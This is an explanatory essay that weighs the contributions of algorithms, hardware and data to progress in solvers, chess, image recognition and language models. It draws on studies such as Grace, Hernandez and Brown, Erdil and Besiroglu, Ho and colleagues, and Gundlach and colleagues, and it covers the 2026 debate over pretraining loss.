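Running new software on old machines in a time-leap experiment controls for the compute used to run a program, but not the compute used to develop it. If a modern Stockfish plays above Kasparov's level on a 1997 PC, the whole gain counts as software progress, although nobody in 1997 had the computers to train its network. Even the older handwritten formula depended on later hardware, because developers tuned it by running many thousands of test games.

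### Wider surveys and their selection problem

Solvers and chess may be unusual. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reviewed a wider set of fields: SAT, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. In these areas, gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so algorithms accounted for between a third and a half of the total.

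Grace describes the data as often noisy, and estimates of hardware's contribution to chess vary widely. Ratings had risen by about 50 points a year over four decades, and perhaps half of that came from hardware. But players' folklore put the gain from doubling processor speed at 60 points, while one rating list's change of computers in 2008 implied 0 to 30. An older estimate, of 200 points for each extra move searched, would imply no software progress between 1978 and 1989, which Grace finds implausible. For factoring, where computing power rose ten-thousand-fold in two decades, she could not tell how much of the progress came from hardware.

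Grace also warns that people tend to report on the problems that have improved fastest. In competitions, SAT solvers improved by 5% to 15% a year, and even 15% a year gives less than a threefold gain over seven years. Yet a researcher who chose examples to illustrate the field's progress listed a problem that took over 3,000 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, a gain of at least 300,000-fold. Mixed-integer programming, where speed had roughly doubled each year, had likewise attracted attention because of its progress. She therefore advises treating many such estimates as optimistic.

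Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson at MIT reduced this bias by taking their problems from textbooks. Theirs is the survey of 113 problems mentioned at the start, in which around half of the running times had barely improved. Gordon (2021) reports in *How quickly do algorithms improve?* that they used 57 textbooks and more than 1,110 research papers to reconstruct the history of each family of algorithms, meaning all those that solve the same problem. For large problems, 43% of the families had improved at least as fast as Moore's law. The textbook sample is broader than Grace's, though it may also over-represent problems with good algorithms to teach.

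Sherry and Thompson counted the steps an algorithm needs in the worst case rather than timing programs. On this measure, improvements are rare and large. A typical family had about eight algorithms, only a couple of which improved on the previous best. Grace found fairly smooth curves, partly because she looked at finished programs, which combine many small improvements. The two measures can give different results for the same field. Linear programming solvers became nine times faster in practice while theory barely changed, so counting worst-case steps would have missed most of that speedup.

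### How far the record applies to machine learning

In all these cases, people had stated the problem precisely before the measurements began. The rules of chess were fixed, and SAT researchers still use a file format that dates from 1993. The results are therefore mainly evidence about algorithms. They cannot show how much a better formulation helps, because every solver is tested on the same statement of the problem.

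Mixed-integer programming does show some of the effect of problem formulation. Adding the limit x + y ≤ 4 improves the formulation of the workshop's problem, and a careful modeller could have included it from the start. Modern solvers find many such limits themselves, so part of the software's 50-fold gain comes from automatic reformulation. Koch and colleagues note that several old problems still remain out of reach unless somebody rewrites them or writes a special program. People also tend to write models that current solvers can handle, so a test collection contains few of the formulations that failed.

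Machine learning differs from these fields in ways that could move the split in either direction. A solver proves its answer correct, so its progress is measured in time saved, but a trained model's accuracy varies with both its data and its training compute. Programmers also wrote most of the software in these tests by hand, whereas training a neural network may itself require the newest hardware. The closest equivalent of a time-leap test is to retrain an old network design on modern chips and compare it with a new one, as researchers have done for image recognition.

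## Image recognition: an old method and faster chips

Image recognition is the case that most supports crediting hardware for progress. By 1989, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories were reading handwritten digits with a convolutional network, which they described in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*. The method stayed on the margins of computer vision for more than twenty years. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a larger network of the same kind, on two graphics cards and won the field's main contest with about 40% fewer errors than the runner-up. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls AlexNet "strikingly similar" to LeNet, the digit reader that LeCun, Bottou and colleagues presented in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998).

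### Convolution and graphics chips

A neuron in such a network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. AlexNet's input was an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, and its first layer had 290,400 neurons. If every neuron had its own weight for every input, that layer alone would need about 44 billion weights.

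In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes input only from a small patch of the image. In AlexNet's first layer, the patch was 11 by 11 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 363 numbers. Neurons that respond to the same pattern in different places share one set of 363 weights, called a kernel. The layer had 96 kernels, so it needed about 35,000 weights. This design assumes that pixels depend mainly on nearby pixels and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) calls these assumptions "strong and mostly correct". They amount to a mathematical model of images, though a much weaker one than the equations of SLAM, because training still has to find the patterns. Backpropagation works backwards from the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would change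 the error, and training then adjusts all the weights to reduce the error.

The first layer needs about 105 million multiplications per image, and none depends on the result of another. A GPU can divide such work among its hundreds of simple cores, because drawing a video game scene also means repeating the same calculation for every pixel. An ordinary processor of the period ran instructions largely in sequence and fetched numbers over a single channel to memory, so it had to wait for data during large matrix multiplications.

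### What changed by 2012

The contest used part of ImageNet, a collection of photographs that paid workers had labelled by hand. Entrants had about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each test image, and the top-5 error is the share of test images whose correct category was not among the five.

| Entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Winner, 2010 | 28.2% |
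| Runner-up, 2012 | 26.2% |
| A single AlexNet, 2012 | 18.2% |
| Five similar networks, averaged | 16.4% |
| Seven networks, two of them pretrained on all 15 million ImageNet images | 15.3% |

The last row is the winning entry. By 2015 the error had fallen to 3.57%, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025).

AlexNet had 60 million weights in eight layers. Training took 90 passes through the images, or five to six days on two GTX 580 cards. If computers had doubled in speed every two years since 1989, a 1989 machine would have needed about 44 years for the same training. Each card had only 3 GB of memory, too little for the whole network, so Krizhevsky and colleagues put half of the kernels on each card and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers.

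Several techniques were new or recent too. Krizhevsky and colleagues ranked the rectified linear unit (ReLU) first among the design's features. A ReLU outputs the neuron's sum if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Older networks used an S-shaped curve that is almost flat for large values, where changing a weight hardly changes the output and learning slows down. In a test, a smaller network with ReLUs reached the same training error as one with the S-shaped curve in a sixth of the iterations, a gain equal to about five years of Moore's law.

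A network with 60 million weights can also memorise 1.2 million images without learning anything general. To prevent this, the Toronto group trained on random crops and mirror images, and used dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons in certain layers at each step. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training iterations needed, so it too relied on fast chips.

Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment that shows how much such techniques can do without a bigger network. In 2022 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy rebuilt one of the 1989 digit networks and added ReLUs, dropout and other later inventions. The error rate fell by more than half with no extra training images, although training took almost four times as long. But some later ideas would have been useless on 1989 machines. A miniature Vision Transformer, a newer design that does very well at large scale, performed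 poorly when Karpathy gave it the same compute as the 1989 network.

Deep networks had lacked labelled data as well as hardware. Earlier image collections held tens of thousands of labelled pictures. In a 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that deep networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation", and they called ImageNet the essential missing ingredient. Skepticism about neural networks was another obstacle. They recalled that reviewers at the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

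### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. Most of their components had existed for decades, but people who built specialised machines in the 1980s mostly designed them for logic programming, then fashionable in AI. Chips made for neural networks had too few buyers to pay for new versions. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005) wrote that dedicated hardware for machine learning "typically ends up in disaster because of cost, obsolescence, and poor software". Video game players had already paid for GPU development, and a GPU ran their small two-layer network more than three times as fast as a 3 GHz Pentium 4.

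Hooker contrasts two systems that trained a network to pick out cats. A 2012 Google project used 16,000 processor cores, while the system in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013) used a handful of GPUs.

An idea that runs slowly on existing chips may never get a proper test. Capsule networks, for example, were meant to cope better than convolutional networks with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and similar chips, which manufacturers have optimised for matrix multiplication. Researchers who cannot train a network at a competitive size cannot find out whether it would do better. Manufacturers design chips for methods that already have a market, because a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and pays off only if the use for it lasts more than three years.

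Researchers also adapt their ideas to the hardware. GoogLeNet, a 2014 network, was based on the idea that most connections between neurons should be absent, which would save arithmetic as skipping zeros does in SLAM. Because GPUs handle scattered zeros badly, the network approximates this sparse structure with small dense matrices.

The same worry now applies to language models. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that chips optimised for Transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, which generates a whole passage at once and refines it in steps. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more hopeful. It argues that researchers can create a market for a new kind of chip by writing algorithms for it before it is widely available.

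Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. Capsule networks, for example, might simply be worse. Her clearest cases are ideas that eventually succeeded, which is how we know they were good. Her argument is convincing about the delay to neural networks, but much less so as a guide to which neglected ideas deserve their own chips.

### Forty-four times less compute

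Two studies measured how the resources needed for image recognition changed after 2012. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI trained open-source versions of about 15 network designs until each matched the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of their copy of AlexNet, and counted the operations this took. The table shows the designs that held the record for fewest operations at some point.

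| Network | Passes through the images | Billion operations per image | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 90 | 0.77 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 0.57 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 24 | 0.14 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 20 | 0.14 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 4 | 0.39 | 44× |

Over seven years, the compute needed to train a network to AlexNet's level halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made each operation about 11 times cheaper over the same period. Together, the two would have made the training roughly 480 times cheaper, with better algorithms accounting for 61% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

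The figure of 44 depends partly on choices about training. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the newer networks' weights adjusted during training, which often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold. Some important networks show little or no gain by this measure. VGG-11 ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's level. ResNet-50, one of the most influential designs of the decade, needed a little under half as much compute as AlexNet.

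Moore's law also understates the growth in compute, because it leaves out increased spending. By one estimate that Hernandez and Brown cite, the compute used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Algorithms had improved 25-fold by then, which is a fifth of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. The comparison is loose because those runs were mostly for games and language rather than image recognition.

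Many people found the factor of 44 surprisingly high, but the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, in *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, thought it ordinary. He had once made a chemistry simulation about a hundred times faster by rewriting it in C and tuning it. Big-O improvements, which change how the work grows with the size of the problem, tend to bring a speedup of more than a thousandfold when they help at all. He argued that there had been no such breakthrough in deep learning for about ten years, so a factor of 44 was to be expected from many smaller improvements.

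Wentworth offers these stories as a reason to take the idea seriously, not as strong evidence. The rewriting example doesn't fit well, because better code makes each operation faster, and Hernandez and Brown counted operations. His point about big-O improvements fits better. Sparse least squares cut the work SLAM requires by a factor of about 3,000, which makes Hernandez and Brown's factor of 44 unremarkable.

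### A model fitted to a hundred networks

Erdil and Besiroglu did not retrain anything. They collected the published accuracy, compute and number of training images for about a hundred ImageNet classifiers and fitted a formula to them:

P = σ(C) · σ(D), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

P is the share of images for which the network's first guess is right. C and D describe the effective compute and the effective data:

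C = 0.889 + 0.159 · (year − 2012) + 0.154 · ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 · (year − 2012) + 0.063 · ln(images)

In the formula, compute and images are multiples of AlexNet's values, 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and 1.28 million images. For AlexNet, every variable term is zero, so the formula gives 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, compared with a true figure of about 63%. Because the two factors multiply, either can limit the result. According to the formula, a 2012 network trained on AlexNet's data could not have passed 86%, even with unlimited compute.

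The year terms represent algorithmic progress. Doubling the compute adds 0.107 to C and raises AlexNet's predicted accuracy by nearly two percentage points. Eight months of algorithmic progress add the same amount to C. After refitting the formula to many resampled versions of the data, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that algorithmic progress was equivalent to doubling the compute about every nine months on average. The year term in D is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so better algorithms mostly helped networks get more out of compute.

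They then used Shapley's rule to divide the predicted improvement between pairs of networks.

| Pair | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-H/14, a large Vision Transformer | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-H/14 | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI attributes about 45% of the overall progress in image recognition to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. Algorithms mattered most in the early years, when nearly everyone trained on the same 1.28 million images. Later, most of the gain came from compute and larger image collections.

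The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval for the doubling time of four to 25 months. Over the seven years that Hernandez and Brown studied, that range implies a gain of between tenfold, about the same as Moore's law, and two-million-fold. The central estimate implies roughly 650-fold, far above their 44-fold, though their 16-month doubling time lies well inside the interval. Part of the difference comes from their target, AlexNet's accuracy, which is easy to reach by later standards. In the fitted model, the halving time is 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and less than one month for 88%. The formula also counts as algorithmic progress any improvement over time that the compute and data figures missed, and it assumes a constant rate because the data were too thin to show any change.

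Later work has reused these historical figures instead of replacing them. The 2025 edition of the safety report by Bengio and colleagues still quotes the 44-fold gain, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses nine months as the rate for vision. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, estimates that ViT-H/14 could in principle have been trained with about ten billion times less compute. That is a theoretical guess about the minimum, and GATE assumes that software can improve only 100,000-fold from its 2025 level.

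### Becoming usable and becoming cheaper

The two studies estimating that algorithms doubled what a given amount of compute could achieve every nine to 16 months both start from AlexNet. They measure how quickly the compute needed by a working method fell, and they don't cover 1989 to 2012, when convolutional networks existed but could not yet handle photographs. Their estimates are therefore compatible with convolutional networks having had to wait for faster chips.

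Whether the method or the chips and data deserve more credit for progress in those years depends on what AlexNet is compared with. AlexNet used the same basic method as the 1989 network and differed from it most in chips and data. The 2012 runner-up had the same 1.2 million images and could have bought the same graphics cards, but its error rate was 26.2%, against 18.2% for a single AlexNet, because it relied on hand-designed image features. So hardware and data largely determined when convolutional networks became usable, and the method then determined which entry won. The worked example at the start had the same pattern.

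Hernandez and Brown think that their 44-fold figure may greatly understate algorithmic progress because it leaves out AlexNet's own advance over earlier systems. They suggest that a new capability of this kind might represent a gain of 100-fold or more. Nobody has measured AlexNet's gain, which would require scaling up the hand-designed systems of 2012 until they matched it. Those systems might never match it, however much compute and data they were given, since they benefit much less from both than learned methods do.

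## Language models: the Transformer and growing training compute

The problem formulation for language models has hardly changed in decades. Given the text so far, a program must assign a probability to every possible next word. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, tested how well people could do this around 1950. The networks, training text and computers have changed enormously since then, so language modelling, like chess, is an example of progress on a fixed problem.

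Next-word prediction needs no hand-labeled data, unlike image recognition in 2012, because the text itself supplies the labels. It also covers many skills at once, since predicting the next word of a contract takes different knowledge from predicting the next word of a proof.

Programs split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how models are scored. A tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", then repeats this for every token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. This average is the pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. If a model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the loss would be about 2.3. The perplexity, e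 raised to the power of the loss, would be 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

The score also measures compression, because a program that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) therefore describes pretraining as training a compressor on a very large body of data.

### The LSTM and the Transformer

Before 2017, the leading networks for this task were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and carries a list of numbers, its memory, from each token to the next. Learned filters called gates control how much of the old memory it keeps and how much new information it adds. Whatever the network retains about the earlier text has to fit into that list. The network also cannot start on the 500th token before it has finished the 499th, so it makes little use of a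 GPU's many cores.

Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017. Like VGGT, it uses attention, but each token draws only on the tokens before it. In "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", the token "it" can draw directly on "trophy", and could do so even if many more words separated them. The whole text is known during training, so a GPU can process all positions at once. The computation grows with the square of the text's length, as it does with the number of images in VGGT.

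The Transformer's design thus suited the available hardware, an example of what Hooker calls the hardware lottery. Studies that count FLOP leave out this part of its advantage, because an LSTM and a Transformer that use the same number of operations can take very different times to train on the same GPU.

### Scaling laws

As training compute grows, the loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law:

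L = E + A · C^(−α).

L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. A and α depend on the method. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss, L − E, so each one lowers the loss by less than the one before.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted this formula to small networks they trained on web text, with E set at 1.9. The last column follows from their exponents.

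| Network | α | Extra compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 1,700× |
| Transformer with older components | 0.089 | 2,400× |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 31,000× |

An improvement that changes only A gives the same compute-equivalent gain at every scale, while one that raises α gives a gain that grows with compute. At these fitted values, every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute raises its advantage over the LSTM about 2.4-fold.

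### A 22,000-fold gain

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most widely used estimate of progress in methods. They collected more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard bodies of text, and fitted scaling laws with extra terms for algorithmic progress. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, far faster than hardware improved under Moore's law.

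Over the whole period, better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient, while training compute grew by a factor of about ten million. On a logarithmic scale, methods account for 38% of the combined gain and compute for 62%.

The 95% interval for the halving time runs from five to 14 months, which over ten years implies a gain of between 17 million-fold and 380-fold. Newer models tend to be larger, so it is hard to separate the effect of the date from the effect of compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 note by Whitfill, who argues that correcting for this could lower the estimate about tenfold.

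### Removing components one at a time

Ho and colleagues' method measures how much training improved but does not identify which inventions were responsible. To identify them, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss. They tested the activation function, the way the network encodes word order, the normalisation that keeps numbers in a workable range, the schedule for adjusting the weights, and the optimiser that adjusts them.

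Each of these changes gave less than a twofold gain, and the choice of schedule made almost no difference. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain, well short of the product of the separate gains. Reverting one component of a modern Transformer can do more harm than its share of the total gain would suggest, because the components work best together.

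Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for improvements they had not tested: 2-fold for mixture of experts, about 3-fold for better data and about 1.6-fold for better tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. The total came to 76-fold, about 1/290 of Ho and colleagues' figure.

### Gains that grow with compute

To explain the shortfall, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and compared how much compute each architecture needed to reach the same loss. The first two rows of the table are measured and the last two are extrapolated.

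| Point of comparison | Transformer's gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 | 7.9× |
| Loss of 4.4 | 29× |
| Compute of a notable model in 2017 | 77× |
| Compute of a notable model in 2023 (1.3 × 10²² FLOP) | 352× |

The last figure applies to a Transformer with older components and the 2020 training recipe, which developers later corrected. Correcting the recipe gives a further 3.7-fold gain at the 2023 level of compute, and all the improvements with a constant effect together give another 2.6-fold gain.

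| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Corrected recipe (Kaplan to Chinchilla) | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other improvements | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

Two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. Ho and colleagues' estimate is 6.5 times larger than the reconstructed total. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisers, many small inventions or errors in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

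For small training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same reconstruction gives a gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law over ten years. Most of that decade's algorithmic progress was available only to those who also increased their compute.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The corrected recipe concerns how to divide training compute between network size and training text. Training a Transformer takes roughly C = 6ND compute, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. With a fixed C, a developer can train a large network on little text or a smaller one on more.

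In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most of any increase in training compute (C) to add parameters, with the number of parameters (N) growing as C^0.73 and the amount of training data (D) as C^0.27. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. They trained a model called Chinchilla this way, and the recipe was named after it. Later work traced the error in Kaplan's recipe to the small size of the test networks, to leaving some parameters out of the count, and to a fixed warm-up period.

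The formulas in Gundlach and colleagues' appendix give the following division of a budget of 10²³ FLOP.

| | Kaplan | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 222 billion | 15 billion |
| Tokens of text | 75 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| Predicted loss | 2.12 | 2.01 |

Because returns to compute diminish so steeply, the Kaplan recipe needs 7.3 times as much compute to match the Chinchilla recipe's slightly lower loss. By the same formulas, the two recipes perform equally well at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the gap in compute grows to 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The mistake was hard to see at the scale where researchers had looked for the rule, and it wasted a lot of compute only as training runs grew.

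This calculation assumes that the Chinchilla formula is correct and that developers followed the Kaplan recipe until 2022. Nobody knows which recipe was used for many of the historical models, so the 3.7-fold gain is what the correction could have contributed.

### How far the extrapolation reaches

The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. Gundlach and colleagues ran the final experiments on eight GPUs in three days. By the 6ND rule, their largest run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the fitted curves to budgets about 65,000 times larger.

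Over such a distance, small errors in the exponents can change the result greatly. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where they had data. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they changed the gap without fixing the curves at a measured point, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.2 million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so their 88% share is more robust than the 3,360-fold total.

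Better settings for LSTMs might also narrow the gap, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. Similarly, people long considered an older optimiser much worse than its successor for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that made it nearly as good.

Other studies give some support to the measured part of the curve. Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 77-fold for 2017 is close to the 60-fold that Ho and colleagues attributed to the same change, and a bit above another group's estimate of 20- to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues' Transformer exponent also matches that of one careful replication. But the exponent is well below the 0.154 that Hoffmann and colleagues found with different text and a different tokeniser, so the slopes may not hold for other bodies of text.

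### The same models, two rates of progress

Because the gains depend on scale, the choice of baseline matters more here than it did for image recognition. For example, Gundlach and colleagues' series of mixture-of-experts Transformers gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM but nothing relative to a dense Transformer, in which the whole network processes every token. The table shows how much compute an LSTM and a dense Transformer would need to match each model, assuming that compute rises 4.1-fold a year and the first model is 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM.

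| Year | Compute used | Dense Transformer would need | LSTM would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 8.2 | 6,700 |
| 3 | 69 | 138 | 298,000 |
| 5 | 1,159 | 2,317 | 13.3 million |

The Transformer's gain over another architecture is the compute that architecture would need to match its performance, divided by the compute the Transformer used. Over the LSTM, this gain rises from a factor of 1,000 to 11,500 in five years, although the developer only buys more compute.

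The bias is smaller when the baseline is recent. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company uses 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, and its 2025 methods would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. If the company instead ran the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget, the older methods might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match them, a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson guesses that AI companies use the first calculation but compare models only months apart, which would keep the distortion modest. He asks them to publish the data needed to check this.

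### Byrnes against the fast estimates

Several estimates put algorithmic progress in language models at three- to fourfold a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that this agreement is a coincidence because the estimates measure different things. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who, as he points out, has never trained a language model, and he relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues.

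He accepts that the Transformer was a huge improvement and that the Chinchilla correction mattered, but thinks other changes to the core learning method have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He treats other work separately: tuning code to particular chips, better data, changes that give a model new abilities without making training more efficient, and methods for handling long texts, which he considers important but cannot quantify. He thinks Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time mostly reflects the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM as budgets rose.

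Byrnes also disputes a claim by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei wrote in 2025 that AI companies regularly find improvements that multiply their effective compute, and guessed that these amounted to about a fourfold gain each year. Over seven years, that rate would multiply efficiency about 16,000-fold. Byrnes reads Amodei as claiming at least a 3,000-fold gain, and he cannot find improvements that would add up to it.

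He suspects double counting. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their peak speed. The company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the rate falls to 40% until engineers restore it to 60%. Anyone who counts the repair as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts all the new chips has counted the same progress twice. One of his readers collected figures that fit this account. Large training runs ran at 30% to 55% of peak speed from 2019 to 2025, with no clear upward trend, so a lot of engineering went into keeping the rate level as the machines grew.

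Some of the disagreement may come from Amodei's wording. When he introduced the fourfold guess, he said an earlier estimate of 1.68-fold a year had left out efficiency and hardware, so the larger figure may include better chips. Several readers also pointed out that he was describing the current rate, not the average since 2018.

Other objections are about what Byrnes left out. One reader listed 15 techniques in published Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, and estimated that one newer optimiser, Muon, gives about a twofold gain. After such comments, Byrnes raised his estimate from 3–5-fold to 10-fold. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the paper covered only 2012 to 2023. The experiments were also small, which is a more serious problem for Byrnes. They would miss any technique that helps only at large scale, so his tenfold figure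 is a weak upper limit.

### The nanochat check

Byrnes tested his account on nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat cost $73, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months.

The 600-fold fall in price combines the effects of everything that changed, so it does not by itself confirm the fast estimates. Byrnes suggests that it might break down into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from tuning the code and 8-fold from better data. Data would then be the largest item, with a third of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend, a rise of about 30% a year in operations per dollar. The others are guesses, and many other combinations would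 also multiply to 600. His slow estimate is therefore compatible with the fall in price, but this breakdown does not show that it is right.

### Data and falling prices

The case for data is strong in this comparison because GPT-2 and nanochat learned from very different text. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learned from a collection carefully filtered for educational value. Beren Millidge makes the general argument in the essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. As Byrnes summarises it, companies pay human experts to write training material, use AI models to generate more, and discard the bad parts.

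Patel and Han tested the idea most directly, and found that better text helped small models more than better recipes did. Earlier evidence was more mixed. According to Gundlach and colleagues, one carefully built collection gave a 10-fold gain in a 2024 study, but most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another.

The results also depend on how progress is measured. Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed bodies of text, and cleaner training data improves loss only slightly. Data matters much more for tests of knowledge and reasoning, which Patel and Han used and on which Karpathy compared nanochat with GPT-2. Architecture and compute will therefore account for most of the progress when it is measured by loss, but data will account for a larger share on these tests.

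Data is also hard to separate from compute when models write it. In distillation, a company trains a large model and uses its answers to train a small one, so the compute used on the large model improves the small model's data. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the fall in the cost of running a model of a given quality. He cites another study led by Gundlach, which found that this cost falls about threefold a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

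One reader objected that distillation should bring only a single gain, when people first adopt it. Byrnes answered that the teachers keep improving. For example, a developer might distil Claude Opus 3.5 into a 100-billion-parameter model and later get equal test scores from a 40-billion-parameter model distilled from Claude Opus 4.5. His explanation is plausible, though these numbers are hypothetical. If he is right, small models keep getting cheaper partly because the largest models keep growing, so a stall in compute would also slow the fall in prices.

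### The acceleration of 2026

Published research contains little about the largest models because companies keep their training details secret. OpenAI broke with this practice in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the loss of 13 of its base models (models before any further training) on a sample of the company's own code that was not in their training data.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which means the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40%. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI began to see transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics at losses below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 started to solve long-standing mathematical problems. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to a typical probability of 47%.

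The loss fell very unevenly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and then a quick drop in loss from GPT-5.3 onwards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster.

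The size of the break depends on how the lines are drawn. Techkoll's Swedish news summary, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as four to ten times. It adds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

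Some of the break could come from how the loss was measured. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published scores may not correct for that. The sample of code is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts that it is. Microsoft has since reported a loss of 0.819 for MAI-2 on the same sample with the same tokeniser, close to the loss of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so at least one model from outside OpenAI gets a sensible score.

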